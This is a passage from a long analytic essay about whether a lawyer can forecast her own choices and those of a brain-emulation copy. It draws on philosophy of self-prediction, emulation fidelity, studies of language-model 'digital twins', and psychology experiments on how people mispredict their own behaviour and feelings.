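Suppose the partner wants a probability while the lawyer is still making up her mind. Some philosophers think she shouldn't have one. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, calls this the strong thesis, which holds that a person choosing among options assigns no probabilities to them. Its main defenders are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi.

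Spohn's argument starts from the idea that the bets a person will accept reveal how probable she thinks something is. Say that going home is worth 4 dollars more to the lawyer than working, and a colleague offers her two bets that she will work. The first costs 10 dollars and returns 15 if she works. She should take it and work, because her net gain of 5 dollars is more than 4. The second costs 4 dollars and returns 6. She should refuse it and go home, because she would gain only 2. Yet the odds are the same, since 10/15 and 4/6 both equal two thirds. If her betting revealed how likely she thought she was to work, she would treat the two bets alike. She doesn't because each bet is in effect an offer of money to work, and only the first offers more than 4 dollars.

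Rabinowicz accepts that a person has no betting rate for an option she is considering, and concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek gives an example of how the two can differ. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would change the expectation it was supposed to measure, but that is no reason to deny that he had one before anyone offered the bet.

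Levi's argument also uses a bet. Suppose the lawyer prefers working and can bet that she will work as part of the same choice. She can make sure she wins, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and if that is her probability, she is certain that she will work. But Levi holds that an option isn't available to someone who is certain not to take it, so going home is no longer an option. Working is the only option left, and a principle of rational choice has nothing to rule out.

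Hájek rejects several of these steps. A diner who is certain that he will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. A rational person needn't be certain that she will choose rationally when the time comes. Even if she is, she may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then she can be unsure what she will do.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Rabinowicz, Levi (2007) clarifies that he isn't claiming that it is incoherent for a person to have probabilities for her own options, provided she doesn't also use them to work out expected values. He calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, since a person should choose the best option however likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz thinks they can be useful even there, because she can save time by giving little thought to unattractive options she is very unlikely to take.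 In any case, the partner wants a number from the lawyer for his own planning, so it needn't help her deliberate.

According to Rabinowicz, Levi also lets people predict their own choices at other times in the same way as they predict other people's. A copy's choice next month would seem to qualify, so even a strict opponent of self-prediction could allow the forecast. But there is a catch. Suppose the lawyer is still undecided, and thinks the copy will agree to work with probability 0.95 if she decides in favour, and 0.15 if she decides against. If p is the probability that she decides in favour, the probability that the copy agrees is

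0.95 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p).

If she tells the partner that this comes to 0.75, then p has to be 0.75 as well. She can't forecast the copy without assigning a probability to the choice she is still making, so the strong thesis rules out the forecast. Hájek raises the same problem with a twin who will choose however he does, and counts it against the thesis. The result is especially odd with a copy, because the forecast is ruled out just when the two minds are closely tied. The thesis would let her forecast the copy's choice if it had nothing to do with hers.

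The better conclusion is that the lawyer can have a probability but should expect it to change as she thinks. Hieronymi's example of a person deciding whether to adopt a child shows how someone can predict her decision while still making it. Her best friend is confident that she will adopt, and she trusts the friend's judgement, so she is confident too. She still hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. She can come to see them that way without forgetting the prediction. Likewise, the lawyer could give the partner a probability based on her husband's opinion of her and keep deliberating.

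### What every forecast leaves out

The lawyer can't reach her answer by running her whole mind through the whole night in advance. Even simulation theory doesn't require this. Stich and Nichols describe it as the theory that a person uses part of her own mental machinery as a model for part of someone else's. The lawyer also has to compress time. If she takes ten seconds to imagine an eight-hour night, each second has to stand for 48 minutes.

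Practice won't remove this limit. Suppose a brain could always predict the result of its own thinking in half the time the thinking takes. It could then predict an hour-long decision in half an hour. But predicting is also thinking, so the brain could predict the result of that half-hour in 15 minutes, and the result of that in seven and a half. After twelve halvings the answer would arrive in under a second, and further halvings could make the time as short as one liked. No brain can do that, so no shortcut can work for every question, though shortcuts can still work for particular ones. For example, the lawyer doesn't need an hour to know that she would refuse to push the client out of a window.

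A brain also has no room for a complete working model of itself that runs alongside everything else it does. The model would have to include the part of the brain that was running the model, with another model inside that, and so on. A system can contain a description of itself, as some computer programs do when they print their own code, but trying to run everything in the description ahead of time leads to this regress.

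An outside computer has its own space and could run faster than the brain. But a complete model of the lawyer's brain would be her copy, which the firm hasn't yet decided to make. Even complete information might not always be enough. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free choice, even with full information about the person and the situation, and even if the choice isn't random.

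The omissions matter only when the answer depends on them, as it can when small pressures add up. Suppose the lawyer has a 7 percent chance of losing patience and going home in each hour of the night. Her chance of staying for all eight hours is 0.93^8, or about 56 percent, which leaves a 44 percent chance that she goes home early. But she imagined only a single typical hour, in which she was still at her desk.

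## Does the copy share the person's dispositions?

Suppose the lawyer correctly predicts that if a client called at six in the evening, she would complain and then work through the night. Her copy will do the same only if the scan and the model have preserved whatever makes her complain and stay. Nobody has a human copy to check, so people still argue about how much of the brain engineers would have to reproduce. Even a flawless copy might go home, because people who face the same choice twice don't always choose the same way.

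### How much of the brain has to be copied

Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that emulations can have different degrees of fidelity, and that higher fidelity costs more money. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered eleven levels of detail, from a single equation for a whole population of neurons down to individual molecules. Engineers also have to choose how often the program updates each cell, and halving the interval between updates typically doubles the computation.

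Some ways of saving money could change the person. Manual checks on a map of a fruit fly larva's brain suggest that software for tracing neurons in a scan sometimes misses synapses. If synapses store memories, leaving some out could erase or distort memories, and the copy might not remember why this client frightens her. Errors too small to notice one at a time could also add up. Linssen and Koene compare them to the hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence test scores, each of which accounts for a tiny part of the differences between people.

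Hanson's "good enough" model relies on the brain's tolerance of small disturbances. The lawyer is still herself after a bad night's sleep or a glass of wine. But these disturbances are temporary, and a modelling error could push in the same direction all the time. If the program makes every synapse in a fear circuit slightly too weak, the errors won't cancel out. Hanson thinks most early models that get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions, would go mad or attempt suicide.

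A copy that engineers had repaired with someone else's settings might be harder to recognise as faulty than a mad one. Suppose the scan doesn't show how strongly the lawyer reacts to stress hormones, so the engineers use the value for a typical person. The copy is healthy and sensible, but less afraid of the client than she is. Her forecasts of what it will do will then tend to be right where she is like most people and wrong where she is unusual. The firm needed her introspection mainly for the unusual parts, since it could have guessed the rest.

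In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) asks whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce someone's personality, character and intelligence. He doesn't think the lack of a body is a deep problem, because engineers who could copy a whole brain could presumably also give it senses, limbs and objects to handle.

Mandelbaum is more worried about the idea that a mental state is defined by the job it does. This idea works well for beliefs. Perception causes them, they combine with desires to produce actions, and people reason from them, so it is hard to see what else a belief needs. He finds the idea much less convincing for experiences and motivations, which may depend on neurochemical details that a wiring map leaves out. If so, a copy made from the map might believe everything the lawyer believes without wanting what she wants.

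Drugs that alter brain chemistry can change how hungry, anxious or reckless someone is without rewiring her brain, so a map of the wiring alone isn't enough to predict what she will do. But engineers could add the chemistry to the model, so this is an objection to copying only the wiring, not to emulation in general. How hard emulation would be depends on how much detail the copy needs. Sandberg has put the chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 at 50 percent, but Mandelbaum thinks that date is far too early if a copy has to match the brain molecule for molecule.

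### Testing the copy against the original

Nobody can say in advance which details matter, so Linssen and Koene propose finding out with functional tests. These would measure the activity of the simulated neurons and how well the emulated person performs a wide range of skills. Developers could then adjust the model to get the highest fidelity their budget allows.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that it is hard to define a single overall measure of fidelity, and that different buyers will make different compromises. There might be several versions of the same person at different prices. The lawyer would then have to ask which version she is predicting, and she may not know how much the firm will pay.

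An overall score could also hide the failure that matters. If a copy matches the lawyer on 198 of 200 tests, it scores 99 percent, even if the two tests it fails are the ones about standing up to clients. The firm therefore needs to test the particular dispositions it is asking about. Dispositions are also harder to test than skills. An examiner can ask both minds to find the flaw in a contract, but to compare how they respond to a bullying client, he has to make both feel bullied.

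The proposal also allows developers to compare an emulation with standard brains instead of with its own original. This is a reasonable check that a copy is healthy, but it can't show that the copy is the lawyer, and it would favour the repaired copy with the typical stress response.

Even a comparison with the original must allow for the original's own inconsistency. If the examiner asked the lawyer the same 200 questions twice, a month apart, some of the lawyer's answers would change. A copy whose answers differed from hers equally often might still be a perfect copy.

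### A perfect copy can choose differently

Suppose the lawyer says yes to a night's work with probability p, and that her copy has exactly the same p. Anyone who knows p should forecast whichever answer is more likely. The forecast is then right with probability

max(p, 1 − p).

To find how often original and copy agree, add the probability that both say yes to the probability that both say no. If their choices are independent, this is

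p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose the person and the copy choose independently between two options, and each picks the first with probability 0.8. The best forecast of the copy's choice is right 80 percent of the time, but the person and the copy make the same choice only 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time.

| Chance of "yes" (p) | Best forecast is right | Two independent runs agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
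| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |

If the lawyer tries the situation once and tells the partner what she did, the copy will match her report 68 percent of the time. Trying it three times and reporting the majority answer would raise the match rate to about 74 percent. If she knows that she usually says yes, she can also do better than a single try by predicting yes, whatever she did today. Accurate self-knowledge built up over years can therefore predict the copy better than a perfectly realistic rehearsal.

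Even a perfectly repeatable copy can disagree with the lawyer. Engineers could make two runs of the copy identical by giving them the same starting state, input and random numbers. But the scan doesn't record the noise that will later occur in the lawyer's own brain cells, and she and the copy will hear different traffic outside the window.

The 68 percent figure assumes that the lawyer and her copy share no random influences, but a copy fresh from the scan shares her mood. Suppose she always says yes on good days and says yes 60 percent of the time on bad days, and that good and bad days are equally common. Her overall p is still 0.8. She and the fresh copy always agree on good days and agree 52 percent of the time on bad days, for an average of 76 percent. As their moods drift apart, the figure falls back towards 68.

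### What happens when people face the same choice again

Researchers can measure how much human choice varies. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries in sessions of about 45 minutes. In one question, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens depending on the roll of a four-sided die, and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. The computer paid out on only one randomly selected round, so students had no reason to diversify their choices across rounds.

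In the first part, the students answered the same questions several times, with others in between, and nobody told them that questions would repeat. Ninety percent changed at least one answer, almost always on questions like the one above, where neither lottery is clearly better. Between 39 and 51 percent of students changed their answer to each of these hard questions, but no more than 6 percent did on any question with an obvious answer.

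These numbers are close to what p = 0.8 would produce. Someone who chooses one lottery with probability 0.8 has a 48 percent chance of switching at least once in three tries, because 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 0.48. Real students presumably differ, with some nearly certain and others close to indifferent. Still, a person who says yes four times in five is a plausible example for a hard choice. For an easy choice, p is probably so close to 0 or 1 that randomness hardly matters.

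Later in the session, students answered the same question three times in a row, knowing it was the same question. Seventy-one percent changed their answer to at least one question. Of those who switched, 79 percent told the researchers they had done it on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. In the first part of the session, students could sometimes give up one token to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29 percent did so at least once.

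Half the participants still changed their answers in a follow-up with payments ten times as large. In other follow-ups, 34 percent changed their answers when choosing between sums of money at different times, and 42 percent did when dividing money among participants. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the inconsistency in their data is deliberate, rather than a result of mistakes or changing tastes.

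This makes the results harder to apply to a copy. A student who picks the safe lottery first and the risky one second, so as to have tried both, isn't choosing at random. If engineers scanned her before the first question, her copy would have no earlier answer to balance and might pick the safe lottery too. If they scanned her between the two questions, the copy would remember the safe choice and might take the risky one. The experiment measures how much people vary when they can remember their previous answers. To measure how much a person varies from exactly the same starting point, a researcher would have to reset that person's brain between answers.

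### Patients who repeat the same question

Transient global amnesia is a rare memory disorder that loosely resembles such a reset. A person suddenly stops forming lasting memories, usually for several hours. Patients can retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, according to *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*. They know who they are but are confused about the time and what is happening, and they keep asking about both.

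*An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* describes the case of Mr. H., a 55-year-old school teacher who went to a New York department store in November 1957 to meet his daughter. He left the family for about 35 minutes, and they found him bewildered, asking where he was and where he was going. His daughter, a physician, noticed that he kept repeating the same questions. By the following day he had recovered, apart from a gap in his memory.

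*Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus* describes a 62-year-old man who asked his wife "what time is it?" and similar questions every ten minutes for two hours. Observers have reported that other patients used the same wording, intonation and gestures each time. People may therefore be far more repeatable than the lottery experiment suggests, and may vary mainly because they remember what they have just said. A copy that the firm restarted every morning from the same saved state would not remember what it said the day before either, so it might greet the partner with the same joke each day.

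This comparison calls for caution because the patient's brain isn't working normally, and the repetition may be partly a symptom of the disorder. In the 62-year-old's case, doctors found a small stroke. An attack also doesn't restore the brain to an earlier state. The patient can become hungrier or more anxious over the hours, even though he can't remember why.

*Forgetting the Unforgettable* reports that language and reasoning stay intact during an attack, and almost anyone in that situation would ask "How did I get here?" Asking it is therefore like an easy choice in the lottery experiment. In these reports, nobody repeatedly asked a patient to choose between two evenly matched lotteries. Relatives are also more likely to mention twenty identical questions than twenty slightly different ones. The cases make it plausible that a restarted copy would repeat itself when one response is by far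 the most natural, but they don't show whether the lawyer would make the same close decision twice.

### Chatbots that imitate real people

Researchers have compared people with another kind of copy, often called a digital twin. They give a language model a long record of what a person has said about themselves, then ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of 1,052 people from interviews of about two hours. The usually quoted result is 85 percent, though some accounts give 86. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the people's own accuracy in reproducing their answers two weeks later, so it isn't the share of questions the twins answered correctly.

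*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of this kind. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, covering personality, reasoning, money and well-known experiments on biased judgement. In a fourth round, about two weeks later, participants repeated the experiments and a set of shopping decisions. The researchers left some answers from the earlier rounds out of the twins' records and had the twins predict them. A yes-or-no prediction scored 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, while a numerical prediction earned partial credit for being close.

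The twins scored 71.7 percent, while the people themselves scored 81.7 percent when reproducing their own earlier answers (their retest consistency). Random guessing scored 59.2 percent, so the twins improved on guessing by 12.5 points and the people by 22.5. The twins therefore achieved a little over half of the people's improvement. Dividing the twins' score by the people's gives about 88 percent, which makes the twins seem nearly as good as the people because it doesn't subtract the score from guessing.

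A good enough copy could in principle predict its original better than a single retest does, so retest consistency isn't an upper limit on how well anyone can predict a person. If all the questions were yes-or-no and people were equally consistent on each, people who agreed with themselves 81.7 percent of the time would give their preferred answer to each question about 90 percent of the time. A forecaster who knew those preferred answers would then be right about 90 percent of the time. This figure is only a rough guide because the actual scoring was more complicated.

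The twins also differed from the people they were modeled on in ways that would be strange in a copy. One question described a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of killing the patient and a flu with a 10 percent chance of doing so. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of their twins did. In a task where the best strategy was to bet on the more frequent outcome every time, all the twins did so, compared with about 30 percent of the people.

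### Which person is the twin a copy of?

A twin can score well by predicting what people in general say. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested for this by inviting the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for a language model given no information about the person and 74.6 percent for one given only basic facts such as age, income and political party. The hundreds of answers about a person's character added almost nothing to this score.

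The detailed records helped somewhat with ranking people. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the twins that knew only basic facts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins varied less from one another than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They resembled the repaired copy with a typical person's stress response, because the language model filled the gaps in each record with something ordinary.

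Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined how well a twin can reproduce an experiment's result without any information about the individual. They reconstructed 12 comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 data. In each, half the participants had seen one version of a question and half had seen another. One comparison tested the framing effect, in which people make riskier choices when a question describes the outcomes as losses instead of gains. The twins reproduced this effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 in people.

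The researchers then tested whether, among people who had all seen the same version, those more willing to take the risk also had more willing twins. The correlation was 0.003, so a person's own twin was almost no better a guide to their willingness than another participant's twin. Across the comparisons, the median correlation was 0.028.

Most of these results come from versions of GPT-4.1, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models might do better, but so far they haven't solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got their best results from GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about political opponents. Newer models did better on some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would need to ask.

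Questionnaires leave a lot out, which is part of the difficulty. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program on the detailed records of up to 650 participants and their actual answers to each new question. Its predictions for the remaining participants still correlated below 0.29 with their answers.

Like the chatbot trained on a diary, the twins are at most simulations, not emulations, because nobody measured the participants' brains. Their failures don't show that an emulation would fail, since an emulation would start from the causes of the lawyer's behaviour rather than a few hundred examples of it. An excellent twin wouldn't show that emulation works, either.

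The twins are more useful for showing how to test a copy. If the lawyer's copy agrees with her on 75 percent of questions, the firm should check how often it agrees with another lawyer. If that is also 75 percent, the tests have shown only that the copy answers like a lawyer, not that it answers like her in particular.

Peng and colleagues also ran a small experiment on how well people predict artificial copies. They asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the average result of five experiments, once for people and once for their artificial twins. The experts were told the average in one condition and had to estimate it in the other. For people, the true effect fell within the range of uncertainty around the experts' average forecast in all five cases. For twins, it fell outside in three, so the experts could not reliably predict the twins from what they knew about people.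 But they were forecasting group averages, not the behavior of their own twins, so the experiment doesn't test projection directly.

### From "my copy" to "emulations in general"

Even if the lawyer is right about her own copy, she may infer that emulations in general would put up with working all night, because she would. That inference holds only if other people are like her and the people whom firms copy are like other people.

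Psychologists have studied the first requirement for decades. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around a campus wearing a large advertising board. Whether they agreed or refused, students thought most others would make the same choice. The researchers called this the false consensus effect. Toubia and colleagues found it again in 2025, when they asked people to give their opinions on public issues and estimate how many others shared them. Supporters of a policy overestimated public support for it, and opponents underestimated it.

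The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that such estimates needn't be irrational. If you know nothing about how others would respond, you are still one member of the group, and your own response is a sample of one. Suppose you start out thinking that any share of students from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely to agree. By Bayes' rule, once you have found that k out of n people agree, you should expect the share to be

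(k + 1) / (n + 2).

If a student starts with a uniform prior over the share of students who would agree to a request, and knows only their own answer, their estimate of that share should be 2/3 if they agree and 1/3 if they refuse. Two reasonable students can therefore differ by 33 percentage points. The same reasoning could explain why people who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma expect more cooperation from others than people who defect do.

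Dawes's defence weakens once other evidence is available. Suppose the lawyer learns that 3 out of 10 colleagues would accept the night's work. Without counting herself, she should expect 4/12, or 33 percent, of all lawyers to accept. Counting her own yes raises this only to 5/13, or 38 percent. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement later found in experiments that people still give their own answer too much weight even when they know how others have answered.

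The defence also assumes that the lawyer belongs to the group she is predicting. Even if she is typical of lawyers, she may not be typical of emulated lawyers, because a few people could supply almost all the copies. Suppose a company scans 10,000 people. Ten of them agree to unlimited copying, and the company makes 100,000 copies of each. The other 9,990 allow one copy each. About 99 percent of the emulations then come from those ten people, and the lawyer's feelings about being copied are very weak evidence of theirs.

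### Who would be copied?

Hanson expects something like this to happen through ordinary economic choices. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what it could earn. Her copies reason the same way, so they keep accepting such offers until wages fall to the lowest level they consider acceptable.

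Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages down, and many of the others would lose their jobs. A large share of all contract lawyers could eventually be copies of one woman. Over time, Hanson expects selection to favour emulations that value life even when it is hard or short.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2016 that humans would at first control which brains were copied and what circumstances the copies woke up in. He thinks most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, so neither law nor conscience would do much to protect them. Employers would select people with docile personalities, make a few dozen trial copies, and use extreme threats to find out how hard the copies could work. Employers could then demand the same effort from every later copy. He predicts that a large majority of emulations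 would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

Hanson called Caplan's claims incredible, though Caplan replied that Hanson had overstated them by applying them to all emulations. Their disagreement depends partly on how closely humans could supervise their copies. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that if a human owner checked on fast-running workers once a day, three or four years might pass for them between visits. The owner would find it hard to know what they could do, let alone keep them obedient. Managers would probably have to be emulations too, and McCluskey expects them to treat their staff with about as much empathy as human managers do.

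In Hanson's account, selection favours people who will accept being copied for low pay, and in Caplan's it favours obedient people. On either account, someone horrified by being copied is a bad guide to how emulations will feel about it, because few or no emulations will be copies of that person. How unusual the copied people would be in other ways depends on how rare the required trait is. If one person in three is willing to be copied, a company can still choose among them for skill and honesty, and the copies may resemble a normal workforce. If only one in a million is willing, the company has to take whoever volunteers, and those people may be unusual in ways nobody anticipated.

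Selection could also affect copies of a single person. Suppose the lawyer's firm orders five versions of her, each with slightly different settings for the details the scan couldn't resolve. All five pass the functional tests. Four sometimes go home at two in the morning, but the fifth never does, so the firm keeps the fifth and makes a thousand more from it. The lawyer's forecast may have been right about most of the original five, but almost all the copies still running come from the one least like her.

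## How well people predict their own behaviour

Even if the firm never selects among her copies, the lawyer can mislead it by being wrong about herself. For example, the partner might ask what her copy would do if told to hide a mistake from a client. She says it would refuse, because she believes she would.

Psychologists have compared what people say they would do with what people actually do for decades. Some ask people for a prediction and then observe the same people later. But someone who has just predicted that she will object to an insult may object in order to be consistent, so many experimenters ask one group to predict what they would do in a situation and put a similar group in it. Comparing the two groups shows how far the predictions miss on average, but not which people were wrong.

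### Good deeds

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked about 250 students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, and how many of their fellow students would. In another experiment, students forecast their choices in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, describes these experiments alongside others from his laboratory, including one in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students.

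| Good deed | "I would" | "Others would" | Did it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help pick up the pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick up the pieces, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People expected others to behave less well than themselves, and their forecasts for others were always closer to the truth. (For voting, each forecaster had read a few facts about one particular student.)

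The jigsaw experiment also shows that people overlook the effect of circumstances when they predict their own behaviour. Bystanders in a group help less, partly because each waits to see what the others do. The students expected being in a group to lower other people's helping by 22 points, and the actual drop was 27. They expected no effect on their own helping. Dunning calls it "misguided exceptionalism" when people understand how circumstances affect others but don't apply that understanding to themselves.

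If the firm wants to know whether the lawyer's copy will be less careful when ten copies share responsibility for a contract, it should ask her how shared responsibility affects other lawyers. She may be wrong about how careful lawyers are, as the students were about how many people help, but she could estimate the effect of sharing responsibility quite well.

The size of the error depends on who is predicting. In an experiment Dunning describes, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later they had the chance to give them. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted.

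People sometimes underestimate themselves, too. In a 2011 study by Rimma Teper and colleagues, students who could easily cheat on a maths test cheated less than other students had predicted for themselves. People are also often too pessimistic about conversations they expect to be unpleasant. *The Zoom solution* reports that people who talked online with someone of opposing views found it much more enjoyable and less stressful than they had predicted.

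### Orders from someone in charge

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the first version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum.

Milgram also described the experiment to 110 other people, including 39 psychiatrists, and asked where they would stop. None expected to go beyond 300 volts, let alone to the maximum. The psychiatrists thought that about one person in a thousand would go that far. They were as wrong about other people as about themselves, so thinking about what others would do doesn't correct the error when nobody has seen how people behave in the situation.

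The lawyer's case is closer to an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*. A stern experimenter in Amsterdam asked each of 149 students for the names of fellow students. He then described a study in which people cut off from all sights and sounds had panicked and hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, and he hadn't let them. He wanted to repeat the study on students, and he asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading their friends to take part, without mentioning the bad effects. He then left the participant alone with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting him anonymously to a research committee.

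A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the situation. Only 3.6 percent said they would write the message, while 31.9 percent said they would refuse and 64.5 percent said they would report him. Of the students who faced him, 76.5 percent wrote it, 14.1 percent refused and 9.4 percent reported him. If the two groups were alike, at least 73 percent of those who read the description mispredicted their own behaviour.

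The forecasters also underestimated how likely other students were to comply. Only 18.8 percent expected the average student to do so. Knowing a student's personality wouldn't have helped them much, because Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange measured six traits and found no reliable differences among students who complied, refused or reported.

People don't obey every order this readily. In *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to insult someone more and more harshly each time he failed at a task, and only 30 percent continued to the end. Writing a dishonest message at a desk is easier than insulting someone, and hiding a mistake from an absent client may be easier still. The lawyer probably pictures herself standing up to a villain, but her copy may get a polite request to leave out a paragraph.

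### Reactions to an insult

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28 percent said they would walk out or confront him rudely.

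Woodzicka and LaFrance then advertised a research job and interviewed 50 women who believed it was real. The interviewer asked 25 of them the harassing questions. All 25 answered every question, and nobody walked out or told him off. About a third politely asked why he wanted to know, usually after the interview was over. The group was small, but if the true refusal rate were 68 percent, the chance of no refusals among 25 women would be less than one in a trillion.

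The forecasters also mispredicted their feelings. Twenty-seven percent expected to be angry and 2 percent afraid, but among the women who faced the interviewer, 16 percent reported anger and 40 percent fear. The more afraid these women were, the less they confronted him, while anger made no difference. Unlike the forecasters, they also risked missing out on a job they wanted.

In 2009, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues tested how well people predict their reactions to racism (Yong, 2009, *People overestimate their reactions to racism*). Half of the 120 volunteers, none of whom were black, sat in a room with two actors, one black and one white. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racist slur. These volunteers later chose one of the actors as a partner for a word task. The other half only heard about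 the incident and predicted how they would react. They expected to be very upset, and between 10 and 20 percent said they would choose the white actor. Of the volunteers who were in the room, 63 percent chose him, and those who heard racist comments were no more distressed than those who didn't.

Kawakami's team also showed some forecasters a video filmed from the volunteer's position. These forecasters did no better. 17 percent predicted that they would choose the white actor, while 73 percent of volunteers did. A more vivid description may therefore not be enough to correct the lawyer's forecast.

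Psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie suggest, in a commentary reported by the Yale Daily News, that people who read about the incident or watched it thought of themselves as egalitarians, and may then have predicted what an egalitarian would feel. Someone waiting for a psychology test may instead think of herself mainly as a volunteer who wants to get on with it. Similarly, the lawyer may answer the partner as a member of an honourable profession, while her copy may think of itself as an employee whom the firm can switch off.

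Larger, more recent experiments have found similar gaps. *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* (Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,116 people in the United States and Hungary. In one, Hungarian students watched an online game in which a player used an ethnic insult and announced that he wouldn't share money with a Roma opponent. Among students who could write back to him, 20 percent objected. Other students saw the same message but couldn't reply, and 70 percent of them said they would have objected. These students had seen the insult itself, so their error can't be due to a poor description of it.

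In an American experiment, 24 percent of participants objected to a remark about Latinos, while 66 percent of forecasters predicted that they would object. There was no clear gap when the remark was about Muslims. 45 percent objected, and forecasters put their own chance of objecting at 50 out of 100 on average. Szekeres and colleagues point out that this insult was more blatant than one in an earlier experiment, and that an objector wouldn't have to deal with the player again. People may predict their own courage fairly well when they risk little by speaking up.

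Before most of these experiments, participants rated how much it mattered to them personally to be free of prejudice. Those who cared more were more likely to predict that they would object, but they weren't reliably more likely to object. So if the lawyer says "I would refuse to hide the mistake", the partner may learn a lot about her values but very little about how she would act. In the last experiment, the people with the strongest values were often unsure how to respond in the moment, and those who were unsure tended to stay silent. The lawyer could ask herself exactly what she would say to the partner, and if she can't think of anything, she should be less confident in her prediction.

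### Forecasts of feelings

People often predict what they will do by first predicting how they will feel. The lawyer might predict that her copy would resign after a public humiliation because she would be miserable for months. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested such forecasts in 1998. In one study, assistant professors expected to be much less happy for years if their university denied them tenure, a permanent post, but former assistant professors who had been denied it were about as happy as those who had received it. The researchers also found that people overestimated how unhappy a break-up would make them.

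Psychologists call this overestimation the impact bias, and they usually give two explanations. People underestimate how quickly they will come to terms with bad news. They also think about the event alone and forget that other things will occupy them, which is called focalism. For example, a professor imagining the letter from the university doesn't think about her dentist appointment, her new kitchen or her daughter's football match.

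Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of the effect came from how researchers asked their questions. A typical study asks people to imagine that their candidate has lost an election and predict how happy they will feel "in general". People may take this to mean how happy they will feel about the election. Afterwards, the researchers ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the election, and people may be thinking about other things when they answer.

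To test this, Levine and colleagues questioned 439 students three weeks before the 2008 presidential election and again one to three days after it. They randomly assigned students to questions about their feelings in general or about the result. Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result, and overestimated only when the questions before and after the election were both about their feelings in general. In further studies, most people misread the general question as the researchers had suspected, and explaining the question reduced the error.

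Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that Levine and colleagues' survey of earlier research had omitted many contrary studies and misclassified others, and that the results of the Levine team's own experiments had other possible explanations. Levine's team answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern remained after they made the proposed corrections. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They disagree about the size of this error and about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel about the event itself.

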